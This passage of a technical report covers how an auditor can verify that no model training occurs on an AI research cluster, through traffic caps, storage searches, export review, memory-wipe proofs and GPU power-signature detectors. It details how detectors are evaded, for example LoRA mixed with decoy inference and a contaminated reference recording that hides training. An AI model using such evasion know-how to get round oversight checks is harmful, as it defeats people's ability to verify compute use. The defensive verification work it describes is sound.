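The trusted server suits a cluster that already keeps a register of approved models. The operator stores the registered weights on one server, checks their hashes there and exempts only that server's transfers to the nodes from the traffic limit. Traffic from the nodes back to the server must still count, because nodes that train together both send and receive data, whereas loading a model only sends data to the nodes. Nodes can also keep common models on their own disks to reduce the number of large transfers.

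Recorded activations are harder to accommodate because they travel in the other direction and are very large. One layer of Gemma 2 9B produces about 7 kB of activations per token, so at the limit of 1 MB/s a job could save them for only 140 tokens a second. The 20 pebibytes of activations that the Gemma Scope project stored would take more than five years to write, even with all 128 nodes of the example cluster writing at that limit.

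The operator therefore has to give storage a much higher limit, or none. But shared storage also connects the nodes, since one job can read what another has written. A reasonable compromise is to let each job write at full speed to a folder that no other job can read until the first one ends. Researchers can still follow the usual sequence of recording activations and then training a probe on them. Two jobs can no longer exchange updates through storage while both are running, but a finished job could still pass updates to a later one, and some low-communication training methods might tolerate the delay. Files that leave the cluster need separate checks, which the next section describes.

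### Training the limit doesn't reach

Limiting traffic between nodes has no effect on training inside one node. The fine-tuning job from the opening table and the 28-day run that trains an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch both fit on a single node. The relevant limits for training at this scale are the caps on GPU-hours, which also have gaps.

Larger groups widen the gap. Scher and Thiergart's groups of 128 chips suit an agreement about the largest models, but one group could train the 8-billion-parameter model in less than two days at the efficiency assumed earlier.

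LoRA reduces traffic even when training spans several nodes, because the nodes exchange gradients only for the adapter. If the adapter has 1% as many parameters as an 8-billion-parameter model, each exchange is about 160 MB instead of 16 GB, and at 1 MB/s takes under three minutes instead of 4.4 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left LoRA for future work and warn that the limits may not work against it.

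The forum post also warns that limits on bandwidth alone might hardly slow reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference. At 1 MB/s, sending each new copy of an 8-billion-parameter model to the nodes that generate answers would take 4.4 hours, while a training step usually takes minutes. But the post says developers could probably work around such delays. On a research cluster, the model register is a better defence than bandwidth limits.

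### Analysis that needs several nodes

Some models, such as Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per weight, need two of the example cluster's nodes. If the first node holds the early layers and the second holds the later ones, the first must send 16,384 numbers, or about 32 kB, across the link for every token. A cap of 1 MB/s would let through about 30 tokens a second, so a 10,000-token document would take more than five minutes to process. Splitting each layer between the nodes would make the job slower still.

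At one byte per weight, the model takes 405 GB and fits on a single node. Many evaluations could use this version, but researchers who study small differences in activations may need full precision. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't fit on one node even at one byte per weight.

For these jobs, the operator can open the fast network between two named nodes and keep the limit around the pair. The two nodes then have enough memory to train a model of up to about 80 billion parameters, by the same rule of 16 bytes per parameter. So the exception should come with a permit, an end date and closer measurement of the GPUs. Settings for the example cluster might look like this:

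| Route | Ordinary analysis job | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Fast network between nodes | Closed | Open within a named group of nodes, by permit |
| Ethernet between tenants' nodes | Alert at 10 kB/s, cap at 1 MB/s and 2 GB an hour | Higher limit by permit |
| Registered models to a node | Full speed, one way | None needed |
| Node to shared storage | Full speed, private until the job ends | Shared folder during the job, by permit |

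The alert threshold on the second line is a hundred times lower than the one Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed. They had to leave room for user traffic, but here user requests and the scheduler's messages travel on separate routes. The lower threshold will produce false alarms at first, for example from software that looks for other nodes when it starts, so the operator should watch ordinary traffic for a few weeks before enforcing it.

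## Checking that no trained model was stored or taken out

Limiting traffic between nodes can't stop a training run that fits on one node, because it needs no such traffic. But the tenant has to save the trained model somewhere to keep it, and move it off the cluster to use it elsewhere. The auditor can look for the model in storage and in data leaving the cluster, and the operator can limit where tenants can save one.

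### What a training run leaves behind

Training programs usually save checkpoints periodically in case the job crashes. Besides the weights, a full checkpoint holds the optimiser state, the numbers the program keeps for each weight to decide how far to move it. In a common setup, each weight takes two bytes, a more precise copy takes four, and two running averages of past gradients take four each, for a total of 14 bytes per weight. The gradients take two more bytes per weight in memory, but programs rarely save them. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the weights alone therefore take 140 GB, a full checkpoint that can resume training takes about 980 GB, and training takes about 1.1 TB of memory.

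Adapters are far smaller. LoRA adds two thin matrices alongside each weight matrix that it adapts. If the weight matrix has d_in inputs and d_out outputs, the thin ones together hold r(d_in + d_out) numbers, where r is a setting called the rank. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with seven large weight matrices whose inputs and outputs add up to 81,920. An adapter of rank 16 for all of them has

16 × 81,920 × 32 ≈ 42 million numbers,

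or 84 MB at two bytes each. Rank 1 needs only 5 MB, and rank 256 needs 1.3 GB.

Most training programs also write a loss log, which records the model's error after each step. They often cache the training text as token numbers and keep a settings file with entries such as the learning rate. These files can be more revealing than a large block of numbers, because an ordinary analysis job has no reason to record an error that falls over thousands of updates. (Training a helper model does, so the auditor should check the permits first.)

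| Trace | Size | Time to send at 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter model, resumable checkpoint | 980 GB | 11 days |
| 70-billion-parameter model, weights only | 140 GB | 39 hours |
| 8-billion-parameter model, weights only | 16 GB | 4.4 hours |
| The same model squeezed to four bits per weight | 4 GB | 67 minutes |
| One billion tokens of cached training text | 2 to 4 GB | 33 to 67 minutes |
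| Adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model, rank 16 | 84 MB | 84 seconds |
| Adapter for the same model, rank 1 | 5 MB | 5 seconds |
| Loss log | Under 1 MB | Under a second |

### Searching storage

The search should cover shared storage, the disks inside the nodes, the memory of running jobs, backups, and any record of outgoing traffic. Backups may still hold a file that the tenant has deleted.

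A program can easily find ordinary model files because the usual formats start with a header that lists the name and shape of each block of weights. It can then compare the files' hashes with the register of approved models. If a file isn't on the register, the auditor can check whether it is a fine-tuned copy of a registered model by comparing their weights, since fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly.

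A renamed, compressed or encrypted file may have no readable header. Encrypted data looks random, and so does much legitimate compressed data, so the search program can't tell which files matter. The operator can instead require the tenant to be able to open any file above a certain size for the auditor and explain it. A file that nobody can open counts as a finding.

Stored activations are the largest legitimate files on an interpretability cluster, and they look like blocks of arbitrary numbers. A folder of activations should come with the text that produced them, so the auditor can pick a few passages at random, run the registered model on them and compare the results with the stored activations.

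If the storage system takes a snapshot once a day, a checkpoint that exists for 100 minutes has about a 7% chance of appearing in one. Hourly snapshots would always include it. It would be even better for the storage server to record the name, size and hash of every file when a job finishes writing it, and to keep that record after the file is deleted. The record would show that a job wrote 16 GB and then deleted it, although the hash would not reveal what the file contained.

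### Leaving few places to save a model

The example policy already keeps registered models in read-only storage, and the operator should check their hashes regularly. At 2 GB/s, a server can hash a 70-billion-parameter model in 70 seconds, so checking the whole register every night takes little server time. The node should also check the hash when it loads a model, since that is the copy it will run.

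The tenant can still save a model among the job's results, so each job needs a quota on all the bytes it writes, including those in files it later deletes. A quota of 5 GB would stop a job from saving an 8-billion-parameter model at one or two bytes per weight. A four-bit copy would fit, but it would probably lose too much detail to be much use for continuing the training. Any adapter in the table would also fit easily.

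That quota is tight for honest users, because it holds the activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B for only about 700,000 tokens. Researchers who record activations on a large scale would need a permit for more space. The auditor should check these researchers' folders first, because they have room for a full model.

The operator can also remove persistent storage from the nodes. A node can start from an image on a central server and keep temporary files in memory, so that nothing remains after a restart. It then has to fetch its model over the network for each job, which takes about a minute for a large model. If the nodes must have disks, the operator should erase the disks after each job, including the space where the operating system puts data that doesn't fit in memory and any files it writes after a crash.

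Automatic clean-up can also destroy evidence. The GPU cluster that EIDF runs for a health-data safe haven deletes finished jobs from its Kubernetes service after one week by default. An auditor who arrived at the end of the month would find records of only the last week's finished jobs, unless the operator had copied the earlier records elsewhere.

### Reviewing what leaves

Health researchers have worked with export reviews for about twenty years. A trusted research environment (TRE) is a secure computer system where approved researchers analyse confidential records without taking them away. Staff check every file before it leaves, according to DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER developing guidelines for the safe deployment of artificial intelligence models*. This check is part of the "Five Safes", a framework that covers projects, people, settings, data and outputs.

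Some of the rules would suit an analysis cluster almost unchanged. Genomics England's *What you can and can't export* bars binary files and any file that reviewers can't view, but usually allows scripts, summary statistics, workflow logs and model metrics. It also allows zip files, because staff can unpack them. Most of what an evaluation produces is text, tables and plots, whereas checkpoints and adapters are normally binary files. A tenant could still disguise a checkpoint or adapter as a permitted file, but an honest tenant who had misunderstood the rules would learn of the mistake when the export was refused.

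Trained models have proved much harder to review than tables. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, by Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, explains that a person can't read millions of parameters, and that researchers could hide confidential data among them. Data scientists have demonstrated such hiding, and Ritchie and colleagues found no clear way for a manager to check for it. Ritchie and colleagues belonged to GRAIMATTER, a British project that drafted recommendations for releasing models from trusted research environments. *GRAIMATTER Green Paper*, by Jefferson, Liley and colleagues, published those recommendations in September 2022 and reported that the environments had no mature processes for the risk.

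The newer guidance in *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole project, with 28 recommendations in six phases from design to release. It assigns each recommendation to a role, such as the researcher or the output checker. It also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do, so that reviewers can spend less time on the safer ones.

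Some environments avoid the problem by not letting any models out. UK LLC, which holds data from long-running British population studies, lets researchers bring AI models in but doesn't let them take any out "under any circumstances". *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) points out a drawback, which is that outsiders can't reproduce the results. On an analysis cluster, the same rule would also stop researchers from publishing their helper models.

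Software can do part of the checking. SACRO, the follow-up to GRAIMATTER, produced a toolkit that assesses tables, plots and statistical models for disclosure risk as researchers create them. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes it as an aid to human checkers rather than a replacement. A related package, described in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022), runs simulated attacks on a trained model to find out how much it reveals about the people in its training data.

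These tools take a file that the researcher has declared to be a model and estimate what it reveals about patients. An auditor checking for training must instead detect models that have been declared as something else. SACRO's division of labour between software and people is still worth copying. On the example cluster, a program could automatically release plain text and tables up to a monthly allowance and send everything else to a person for review.

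For helper models, Ritchie and colleagues more usefully suggest requiring the researcher to demonstrate that the model came from running a particular piece of code. The reviewer can rerun a probe's training in minutes and compare the results. For an autoencoder of 7.5 billion parameters, a full rerun would take as much compute as the original training, but without one the reviewer has little chance of finding a hidden adapter, which would take up about half a percent of the file.

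Review also takes time. *Requesting work (outputs) out of the TRE*, from the HIC environment in Dundee, allows one to three days for simple files and warns that AI models may take significantly longer. Ritchie and colleagues think detailed review of models is feasible because researchers rarely ask to release one. Such requests may not be rare on an interpretability cluster, since the Gemma Scope project alone released more than 400 autoencoders.

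The operator should check transfers between tenants as well as what leaves the cluster. When a researcher moves a model between two projects inside the Dundee environment, HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* treats the move as an export from one project and an import to the other. An analysis cluster could do the same when one tenant passes a helper model to another, which would keep the permit records accurate.

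The UK Biobank case shows what can happen when outputs aren't reviewed. UK Biobank is a charity that gives researchers access to health data from 500,000 volunteers. In March 2026, *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), a briefing by the campaign group medConfidential, said that the charity was running its research platform "seemingly without output checking". In April, *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026), by the British minister Ian Murray, reported that three listings on Alibaba's shopping platforms appeared to offer the data for sale, and that at least one seemed to cover every volunteer. UK Biobank cut off the research institutions it identified as the source and suspended downloads.

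The repair was slow. *UKB-RAP*, UK Biobank's plan for reopening from September, allowed no downloads at first, then downloads subject to manual checks with limited capacity, with an automated system to follow by early 2027. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reported that more than 20,000 researchers had lost access in the meantime, and that some remained barred because they hadn't removed participant data from their private code repositories. Code repositories are also an easily overlooked way to take files out of an AI cluster, since most tenants synchronise their code with an outside service every day.

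### Limiting outgoing bandwidth

A limit on outgoing bandwidth works even on files that the reviewers fail to recognise. AI companies already use such limits to make their own models hard to steal. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic includes one in its ASL-3 security measures, which protect more capable models.

The limit has to apply to the cluster's total outgoing traffic. If each of the 128 nodes could send out 1 MB/s, together they could transfer a 70-billion-parameter model in 18 minutes. Even if the whole cluster were limited to 1 MB/s, sending a rank-16 adapter would take only 84 seconds, and the transfer would hardly show up among ordinary results.

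A rate limit alone also lets too much data out over a long period. A link at 1 MB/s can carry 2.6 TB in 30 days, enough for 18 copies of the larger model, so each tenant needs a monthly volume limit too. The model clause lets a tenant export ten million tokens of generated text a month without a permit, which is about 40 MB as ordinary text. A volume limit near that figure would block the 84 MB adapter. The 5 MB adapter would still fit several times over, but a program that checks whether exported text reads like language should flag a plain list of numbers.

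The low rate also lets an honest operator keep a full copy of everything that left the cluster in a month, because 2.6 TB fits on a single disk. An auditor can examine that copy if a suspicion arises later. The copy has to contain readable files, so tenants' encrypted connections should end at a gateway that the operator controls. Interactive sessions should also pass through the gateway and be recorded, since a tenant can copy whatever appears on the screen.

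An auditor that doesn't trust the operator needs its own record of the cluster's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes a device on the data centre's outside connection that captures, hashes and timestamps all traffic in both directions. If asked later, the operator must show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. In a related design by Cankaya, the auditor receives only the hashes and the operator keeps the data. If the operator can't produce the data behind a hash, it fails the check.

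Producing the data isn't enough, because the data might contain a disguised model, so Cankaya wants nearly all outgoing traffic to be reproducible by repeating the declared computation. If a repeated job gives slightly different answers each time, a cheat can hide information in the differences. Much of the traffic on a real cluster, such as remote logins, isn't model output, and Cankaya leaves open how much of it an operator could make reproducible.

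A state could also send data out through radio signals or power lines. Cankaya thinks limiting such channels to below kilobits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, a 70-billion-parameter model would take 35 years to send, the 84 MB adapter about eight days and the 5 MB adapter under 12 hours.

### Wiping memory between jobs

Without disks, a model can survive the end of a job only in memory. An honest operator can remove it by restarting the node and overwriting its memory. An auditor who doesn't trust the operator needs evidence that nothing remains in memory, which a proof of secure erasure can provide. The auditor makes the machine fill its memory with data the auditor chose, then asks for pieces of it back. If the machine can return any piece immediately, it had no room to keep anything else.

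The earliest version, from 2010, required the auditor to send as much random data as the device had memory. samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, a post from the hardware firm Amodo, calculates that a rack with 500 TB to fill would need two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. Amodo instead has the machine generate the data from a short seed. Each location n gets a label

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(p_k)),

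where H is a hash function and p₁ to p_k are earlier locations. The machine can't compute a label without first computing the ones it depends on.

A cheat might keep a model in part of the memory and recompute the missing labels when the auditor asks for them. The auditor prevents this by limiting the time to answer. In Amodo's test, the processor could compute 40.9 million hashes a second and had one millisecond to answer, enough for 40,900 hashes. Amodo arranged the labels so that rebuilding a missing one would take at least 65,536 hashes.

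Filling memory this way takes a lot of computation, because the machine has to calculate and discard many intermediate labels. The simplest arrangement would have taken 61 hours for 130 GiB, but samdorey estimates that Amodo could wipe a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips in about 43 minutes by dividing the memory into smaller blocks and filling them in parallel. If a node on the example cluster took equally long, a wipe after every four-hour job would use 15% of the cluster's time.

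Disks make proof of erasure far slower. Amodo's 1 TB test drive had an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB/s, but it slowed sharply after about 12 GiB and averaged 160 MiB/s over the whole disk. At such speeds, wiping the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. This is a strong reason to use diskless nodes if the auditor wants proof of erasure.

An 84 MB adapter would take up about 0.013% of the 640 GB of GPU memory in a node. To have a 95% chance of hitting that space at least once, the auditor needs about 23,000 random challenges, which would take 23 seconds at one millisecond each. But the auditor also has to work out the right answers, which samdorey calls the slow part.

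The proof is reliable only to the extent that the machine is isolated. Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues point out in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that a device can easily defeat most of these protocols if another device can compute the answers for it. On a cluster, neighbouring nodes can be reached in microseconds, and they could also hold the model while the first node passes its test. So the auditor has to wipe everything at once, including the memory in the network switches, which Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to do.

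Tests of complete protocols have used very small devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared seven protocols on three microcontrollers, none with more than 440 KB of memory. Some protocols can prove the erasure of only part of a device's memory, and one older design can prove only 1/32 of it. An auditor should therefore check what fraction of the memory a proof covers before accepting it.

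On large machines, some memory will always remain unwiped, because the wiping program and the operating system need memory to run. Amodo wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB in a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and expects to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped on larger systems. A useful copy of an 8-billion-parameter model would not fit in 1 GiB, but a dozen rank-16 adapters would.

### When finding nothing counts as evidence

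An empty search is useful evidence only if a tenant who trained a model would probably have left a file. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a tenant trained a model. If tenants who train are careless and leave a recognisable file 90% of the time, an empty search lowers that chance to about 1%. If they are careful and leave such a file just 5% of the time, it falls only to about 9.5%.

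A tenant could also train a model without ever saving it to a file. In a four-hour job, they could tune an 8-billion-parameter model for 100 minutes, query it for the remaining 140, and export only the answers. That would break the no-training claim, but every control in this section could work perfectly without revealing it. To catch it, the auditor has to know what the GPUs were computing.

Storage controls are more effective against long training runs. If nothing can pass from one job to the next, no run can be larger than a single job, which is about 1/170 of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Adapters are again the exception, because a rank-16 adapter and its optimiser state take up about 0.6 GB. This fits within a 5 GB quota, so a tenant could continue training the adapter over many jobs.

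A search that finds no trained model is strong evidence only if the controls cover every place that can hold data and every way to take data out. On the example cluster, that includes the backup site, the small management computers inside the servers, the operator's own laptops, and any drive that a technician takes out of the building. The controls must also run for the whole period. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit link with no transfer limit, a 70-billion-parameter model could be copied out in under two minutes and an adapter in less than a tenth of a second, so five minutes of maintenance with the recording switched off would be long enough to copy out either one.

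The auditor can test the storage record and the exit review with dummy files. Cooperating tenants save 84 MB of random numbers, which are harmless if they get out, in each place they can write to, under various names and formats. They then try to export some of the files with their ordinary results. Every dummy should appear in the storage record, and the reviewers should stop every one that a tenant tries to export. If the reviewers stop 20 out of 20, the auditor can be 95% confident that they catch at least 86% of files like these. A more carefully disguised model may be harder to catch.

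## Measuring whether the GPUs are training

A tenant who trains a model and deletes it within the same job may leave no file to find, but the training still affects how much power the GPUs draw, how much memory they use and how often they exchange data. Four studies from 2026 tried to detect training from such signs without reading code or weights. Most of their detection rates are well above 90%, but nearly all the jobs they tested were ordinary training, disguised training or ordinary inference. An interpretability cluster runs many jobs that fall between training and inference.

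### The physical signs of training

Training on a token takes roughly three times as much energy as inference because of the backward pass, but an auditor can use this difference only if they know how many tokens a job processed. (The next section covers power as a measure of total compute.) Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations performed per byte moved from memory, doesn't reliably distinguish training from other work either. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training jobs on an H100, and 101 of them had an intensity within the range for training.

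The weight update is more distinctive. The GPU reads each weight, its gradient and its optimiser state from memory, does a little arithmetic and writes the results back. Memory speed limits this work, so the arithmetic units mostly wait and the current briefly drops. Memory speed also limits text generation, but continuously, whereas the update causes one dip per training step. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update distinguishes training more than any other feature does. With LoRA the dip is much shorter, because the GPU updates only the adapter.

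Training on many GPUs also makes their power use rise and fall repeatedly. The GPUs compute at nearly full power, pause together to exchange gradients, and start again. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply for training racks, reports that an H100's power drops by about 80% within milliseconds during the exchange. A job on 50,000 GPUs might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports that on real H100 jobs these swings repeated at intervals of one second to tens of seconds. They can also show up on the electricity grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of measurements from the utility Dominion that contained an oscillation of about 0.4 cycles per second, which people first mistook for a stability problem.

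The rhythm is clear mostly in large runs. When a fine-tuning job fits on one node, its GPUs exchange gradients over fast internal links, and the pauses are short. A job on a single GPU exchanges no gradients, so the auditor has to rely on signs of the backward pass and the weight update.

### Readings from the GPU itself

Nvidia's management software, NVML, reports nine basic readings on all recent Nvidia GPUs: processor and memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the rest of the server. Rahman and Tajdari collected them once a second without measurably slowing the jobs. More detailed profiling tools can add 1,200 to 5,300% to a job's running time, so an operator couldn't leave them on. The basic readings contain none of the tenant's text, code or weights.

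The study covered nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre GPU newer than the H100, on machines with up to eight GPUs. It included 867 training runs, nearly half of them disguised, 352 inference runs, and 185 runs of other kinds, such as physics simulations and video rendering. Rahman and Tajdari cut the readings into short windows and calculated 166 features of each, such as how much the power varied and whether the pattern repeated. They then fitted two random forests, programs that build hundreds of decision trees from random parts of the data and combine their answers. The first separated AI work from other jobs. The second separated training from other AI work, using only patterns over time, so that a tenant couldn't disguise training just by lowering the power.

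With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time and mislabeled 3.06% of other work as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the examples and tested the classifier on it, the classifier was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised jobs. An operator could therefore probably use such a classifier on a new model of Nvidia GPU without building a new one.

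They then attacked their own classifier over five rounds, designing new disguises in each round and adding them to its examples. The first version missed some disguises entirely. After the classifier had learned from examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time, but a real tenant might invent one that it has never met. To estimate how well it would cope, Rahman and Tajdari left out each of 20 families of disguise in turn:

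- Disguises that spread training over several GPUs did worst for the tenant, and the classifier caught them at least 99.6% of the time.
- Among single-GPU disguises made without access to the classifier, the hardest was training that deliberately underused the GPU, at 59%.
- When the disguise drew on full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, detection averaged 87% for full fine-tuning and 43% for LoRA.

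The 43% detection rate is an average over only three variants, but it should worry the operator of a research cluster most, because LoRA on one GPU is a convenient way for a tenant to fine-tune a model and the classifier is weakest there. The operator can at least keep how the classifier works secret, since the tenant needed to know this to get detection that low.

Some disguises were visible in the power drawn by the rest of the computer. Rahman and Tajdari also measured a desktop computer's power at the wall socket. For ordinary AI and scientific jobs, it was 68 to 80 watts higher than the GPU's reported power. Four kinds of disguise kept the main processor so busy that the difference rose to between 180 and 230 watts. An operator that already has power meters in its racks could compare their readings with the GPUs' reported power at little cost.

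The study did not test jobs on more than one node, services that answer many users at once, or disguises written at a lower level than PyTorch. Omitting multi-user services matters even on a small cluster, because tenants often share one running copy of a popular model.

### When the operator controls the readings

If the operator is honest and tenants have no administrator rights, the readings are genuine and the detection rates above roughly apply. A dishonest operator doesn't need to disguise the training workload, because it can invent readings or replay earlier ones from a permitted job while the GPU trains.

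Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their results would depend on. The software must read the values from a place the operator can't alter. The GPU side must sign the values, along with proof that they are fresh, using a key held in hardware, so that nobody can substitute an old recording. And the machine must check the monitoring program when it starts, because otherwise the operator could install a version that labels everything as inference.

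*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how the signing would work. The chip creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The auditor receives the public key before any measurements begin, and can use it to check that a signed reading came from that chip. But a valid signature doesn't show that the reading is accurate, because someone could corrupt the value before the chip signs it.

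Today's AI chips have performance counters that count operations and memory transfers. According to O'Gara and colleagues, users can reset these counters, so an auditor would need a separate "secure meter" that users can't reset. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that shields a program from the rest of the machine, could collect the readings, but it is not designed to withstand an operator with unsupervised physical access. Changes to the chips could take several years to reach production.

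When a supplier offers a protected meter, the auditor should ask what kind of protection it has. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof only if no relevant attacker could alter it. A device is tamper-resistant if some attackers lack the resources to alter it, and tamper-evident if an inspector can easily tell afterwards that someone has. A tamper-evident seal and a random inspection may well be enough for an annual audit of a research cluster, but a rival government would need much more.

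Until such meters exist, the built-in readings are good evidence about tenants but weak evidence about the operator. An independent power meter on the rack would expose a crude forgery, such as an idle reading from a busy GPU, but not a replayed recording of a permitted job that drew similar power.

### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current in the GPU's power cable instead of relying on the GPU's own readings. They used a Rogowski coil, a loop that clamps around a wire and picks up changes in the wire's magnetic field. The coil needs no connection to the GPU's software, and the auditor can own it.

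The recordings came from one H200, a GPU with the same architecture as the H100 but more memory. Each lasted five seconds, at about 10 million readings a second. The 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each during inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 other workloads such as sorting and copying data. A random forest classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it was not trained on.

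The very fast sampling was mostly unnecessary. Almost all the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 of the readings. At two bytes per reading, the 1,024 GPUs of the example cluster would produce about 20 gigabytes of data a second at the full rate and about 80 megabytes a second at the lower rate. The lower rate would still add up to about 200 terabytes a month, so the auditor would want to analyse the signal on site and keep only the suspicious parts. By comparison, a month of all nine built-in readings from every GPU would take less than 100 gigabytes at four bytes each.

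Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways: splitting up the weight update, slowing the job down, mixing training with decoy inference, and mixing LoRA with decoy inference. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught each of the first three at least 99% of the time. It caught LoRA mixed with decoy inference only 48 to 88% of the time, because the update took up about 1% of each recording and hardly changed the averages that the classifier used.

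They fixed most of this with an added rule that looks for the update itself. The rule computes the depth of the deepest dip in the current,

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median over the recording).

Steady work gives a depth near zero, and the diluted LoRA recordings typically gave about 0.68. An idle moment also causes a dip, so the rule also checks the frequencies within the dip. A dip from a weight update consists mostly of slow fluctuations, while an idle GPU leaves mostly fast electrical noise. With this rule, the classifier caught at least 98% of the diluted LoRA. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold so that the rule added no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it did add some on recordings they had kept out of the calibration.

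The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. That would be a serious loss for a company training a very large model. But the billion-token fine-tuning job used throughout these sections takes a little over four hours on one node at ordinary efficiency, and the slowdown would stretch it to between 6 and 14 hours. A tenant who wanted the result badly enough would wait that long. The slowdown therefore deters hidden training on a research cluster much less than it would deter violations of an agreement about the largest models.

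The hardware may also limit where this method works. The H200 in the test was a card with its own power cable, but the H100s in most eight-GPU servers plug into a shared board, so an auditor might have to measure the supply to the whole board. Nobody has published a test of one probe covering several GPUs. The study's inference jobs processed prompts without generating text, so they covered just one part of what ordinary users do.

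### Learning only the permitted work

Both classifiers so far learned from examples of training, so they can miss training that is disguised in a new way. The auditor can instead record what permitted work looks like on the actual machine and flag everything else. Scher and Thiergart proposed this signature check, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) appears to be the first to test it with measurements from outside the chip.

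Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a very small language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. The detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits a set of recordings at random until each one is alone. An unusual recording ends up alone after only a few splits and gets a high score. Kimpson fitted the forest to recordings of permitted work, then set the threshold so that 95% of a separate set of such recordings scored below it. An alarm started when three out of five successive windows scored above the threshold.

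The detector had seen no examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On the main test day, Kimpson hid bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, inside permitted inference. The detector caught all 188 of the bursts that counted, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, although 47 of them began while an earlier alarm was still on.

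The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but more than eight of those hours were idle time. It raised none during text generation, but that part of the test lasted less than half an hour, so the result is still statistically compatible with up to about six false alarms an hour. The disguises did not include diluted LoRA, and Kimpson did not adjust any of them to beat the detector.

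#### How the reference recording can fail

The method depends on its reference, which consists of the two sets of permitted recordings. If the inspectors record text generation but forget to record an idle GPU, the detector treats idleness as suspicious. In Kimpson's test, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because the auditor notices it at once and can record what was missing.

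The same omission can also cause a silent failure. If idle time is missing from the recordings used to fit the forest but present in those used to set the threshold, the idle windows get high scores and push the threshold up. In the test, it rose from 0.629 to 0.786. All 188 training bursts scored below the new threshold, so the detector missed them. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so to the auditor its output looked as if no training had taken place.

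An operator can deliberately cause a silent failure by training while the auditor records the reference. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold completely hid the least conspicuous training run. The other set of windows is used to fit the forest, so including training there makes the forest score training as normal. When training made up 7% of that set, the detector no longer flagged any full fine-tuning, although it still caught LoRA.

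An auditor can find some of these faults with a positive control, which is a run of known training that the detector should flag. A working detector flagged every window of an undisguised training job. The detector with the missing idle recordings flagged 0.17% of windows, so a single control run would have exposed it. But the detector with 18 contaminated windows would have passed, because it flagged more than 99% of undisguised training even though it missed the hidden run. A useful control therefore has to look as much like permitted work as the training the auditor is worried about does, for example a small LoRA job on a GPU that is also serving inference.

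The auditor should also watch the reference being made, over more than one session, while controlling the job's code and the machine. A short reference from a single day flagged 29% of the same kind of text generation on other days, although the job hadn't changed. Kimpson's full reference used several days and was much more stable.

An alarm from a signature check means only that the GPU did something undeclared. When the GPU ran ordinary non-AI work that was missing from the reference, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time. New experiments on a research cluster could also trigger the alarm, and interpretability researchers start them throughout the day. The method seems to suit the separate queue of reviewed programs, where the same benchmarks run unchanged for months. For tenants' own code, a classifier that has learned to recognize training would probably cause fewer needless investigations.

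### A meter for the whole building

One meter on the main power supply would be much simpler to guard than a thousand probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies what such a meter could detect. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated the power readings. They took their model of training from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), in which the computing phase fills 55 to 80% of each cycle. They wrote their own model of inference and did not check it against real traces.

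A regular cycle should appear as a peak at one frequency, but real training speeds up and slows down as chips heat up or links get congested. Even a small drift, of 0.1 cycles a second, cut a standard test for a fixed peak from 98% detection to 59%. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to follow a wandering tone. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames, measures how far each frequency stands out in each frame, and looks for the best continuous path:

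V = (1/36) × [sum of L along the path − total number of frequency steps the path moves].

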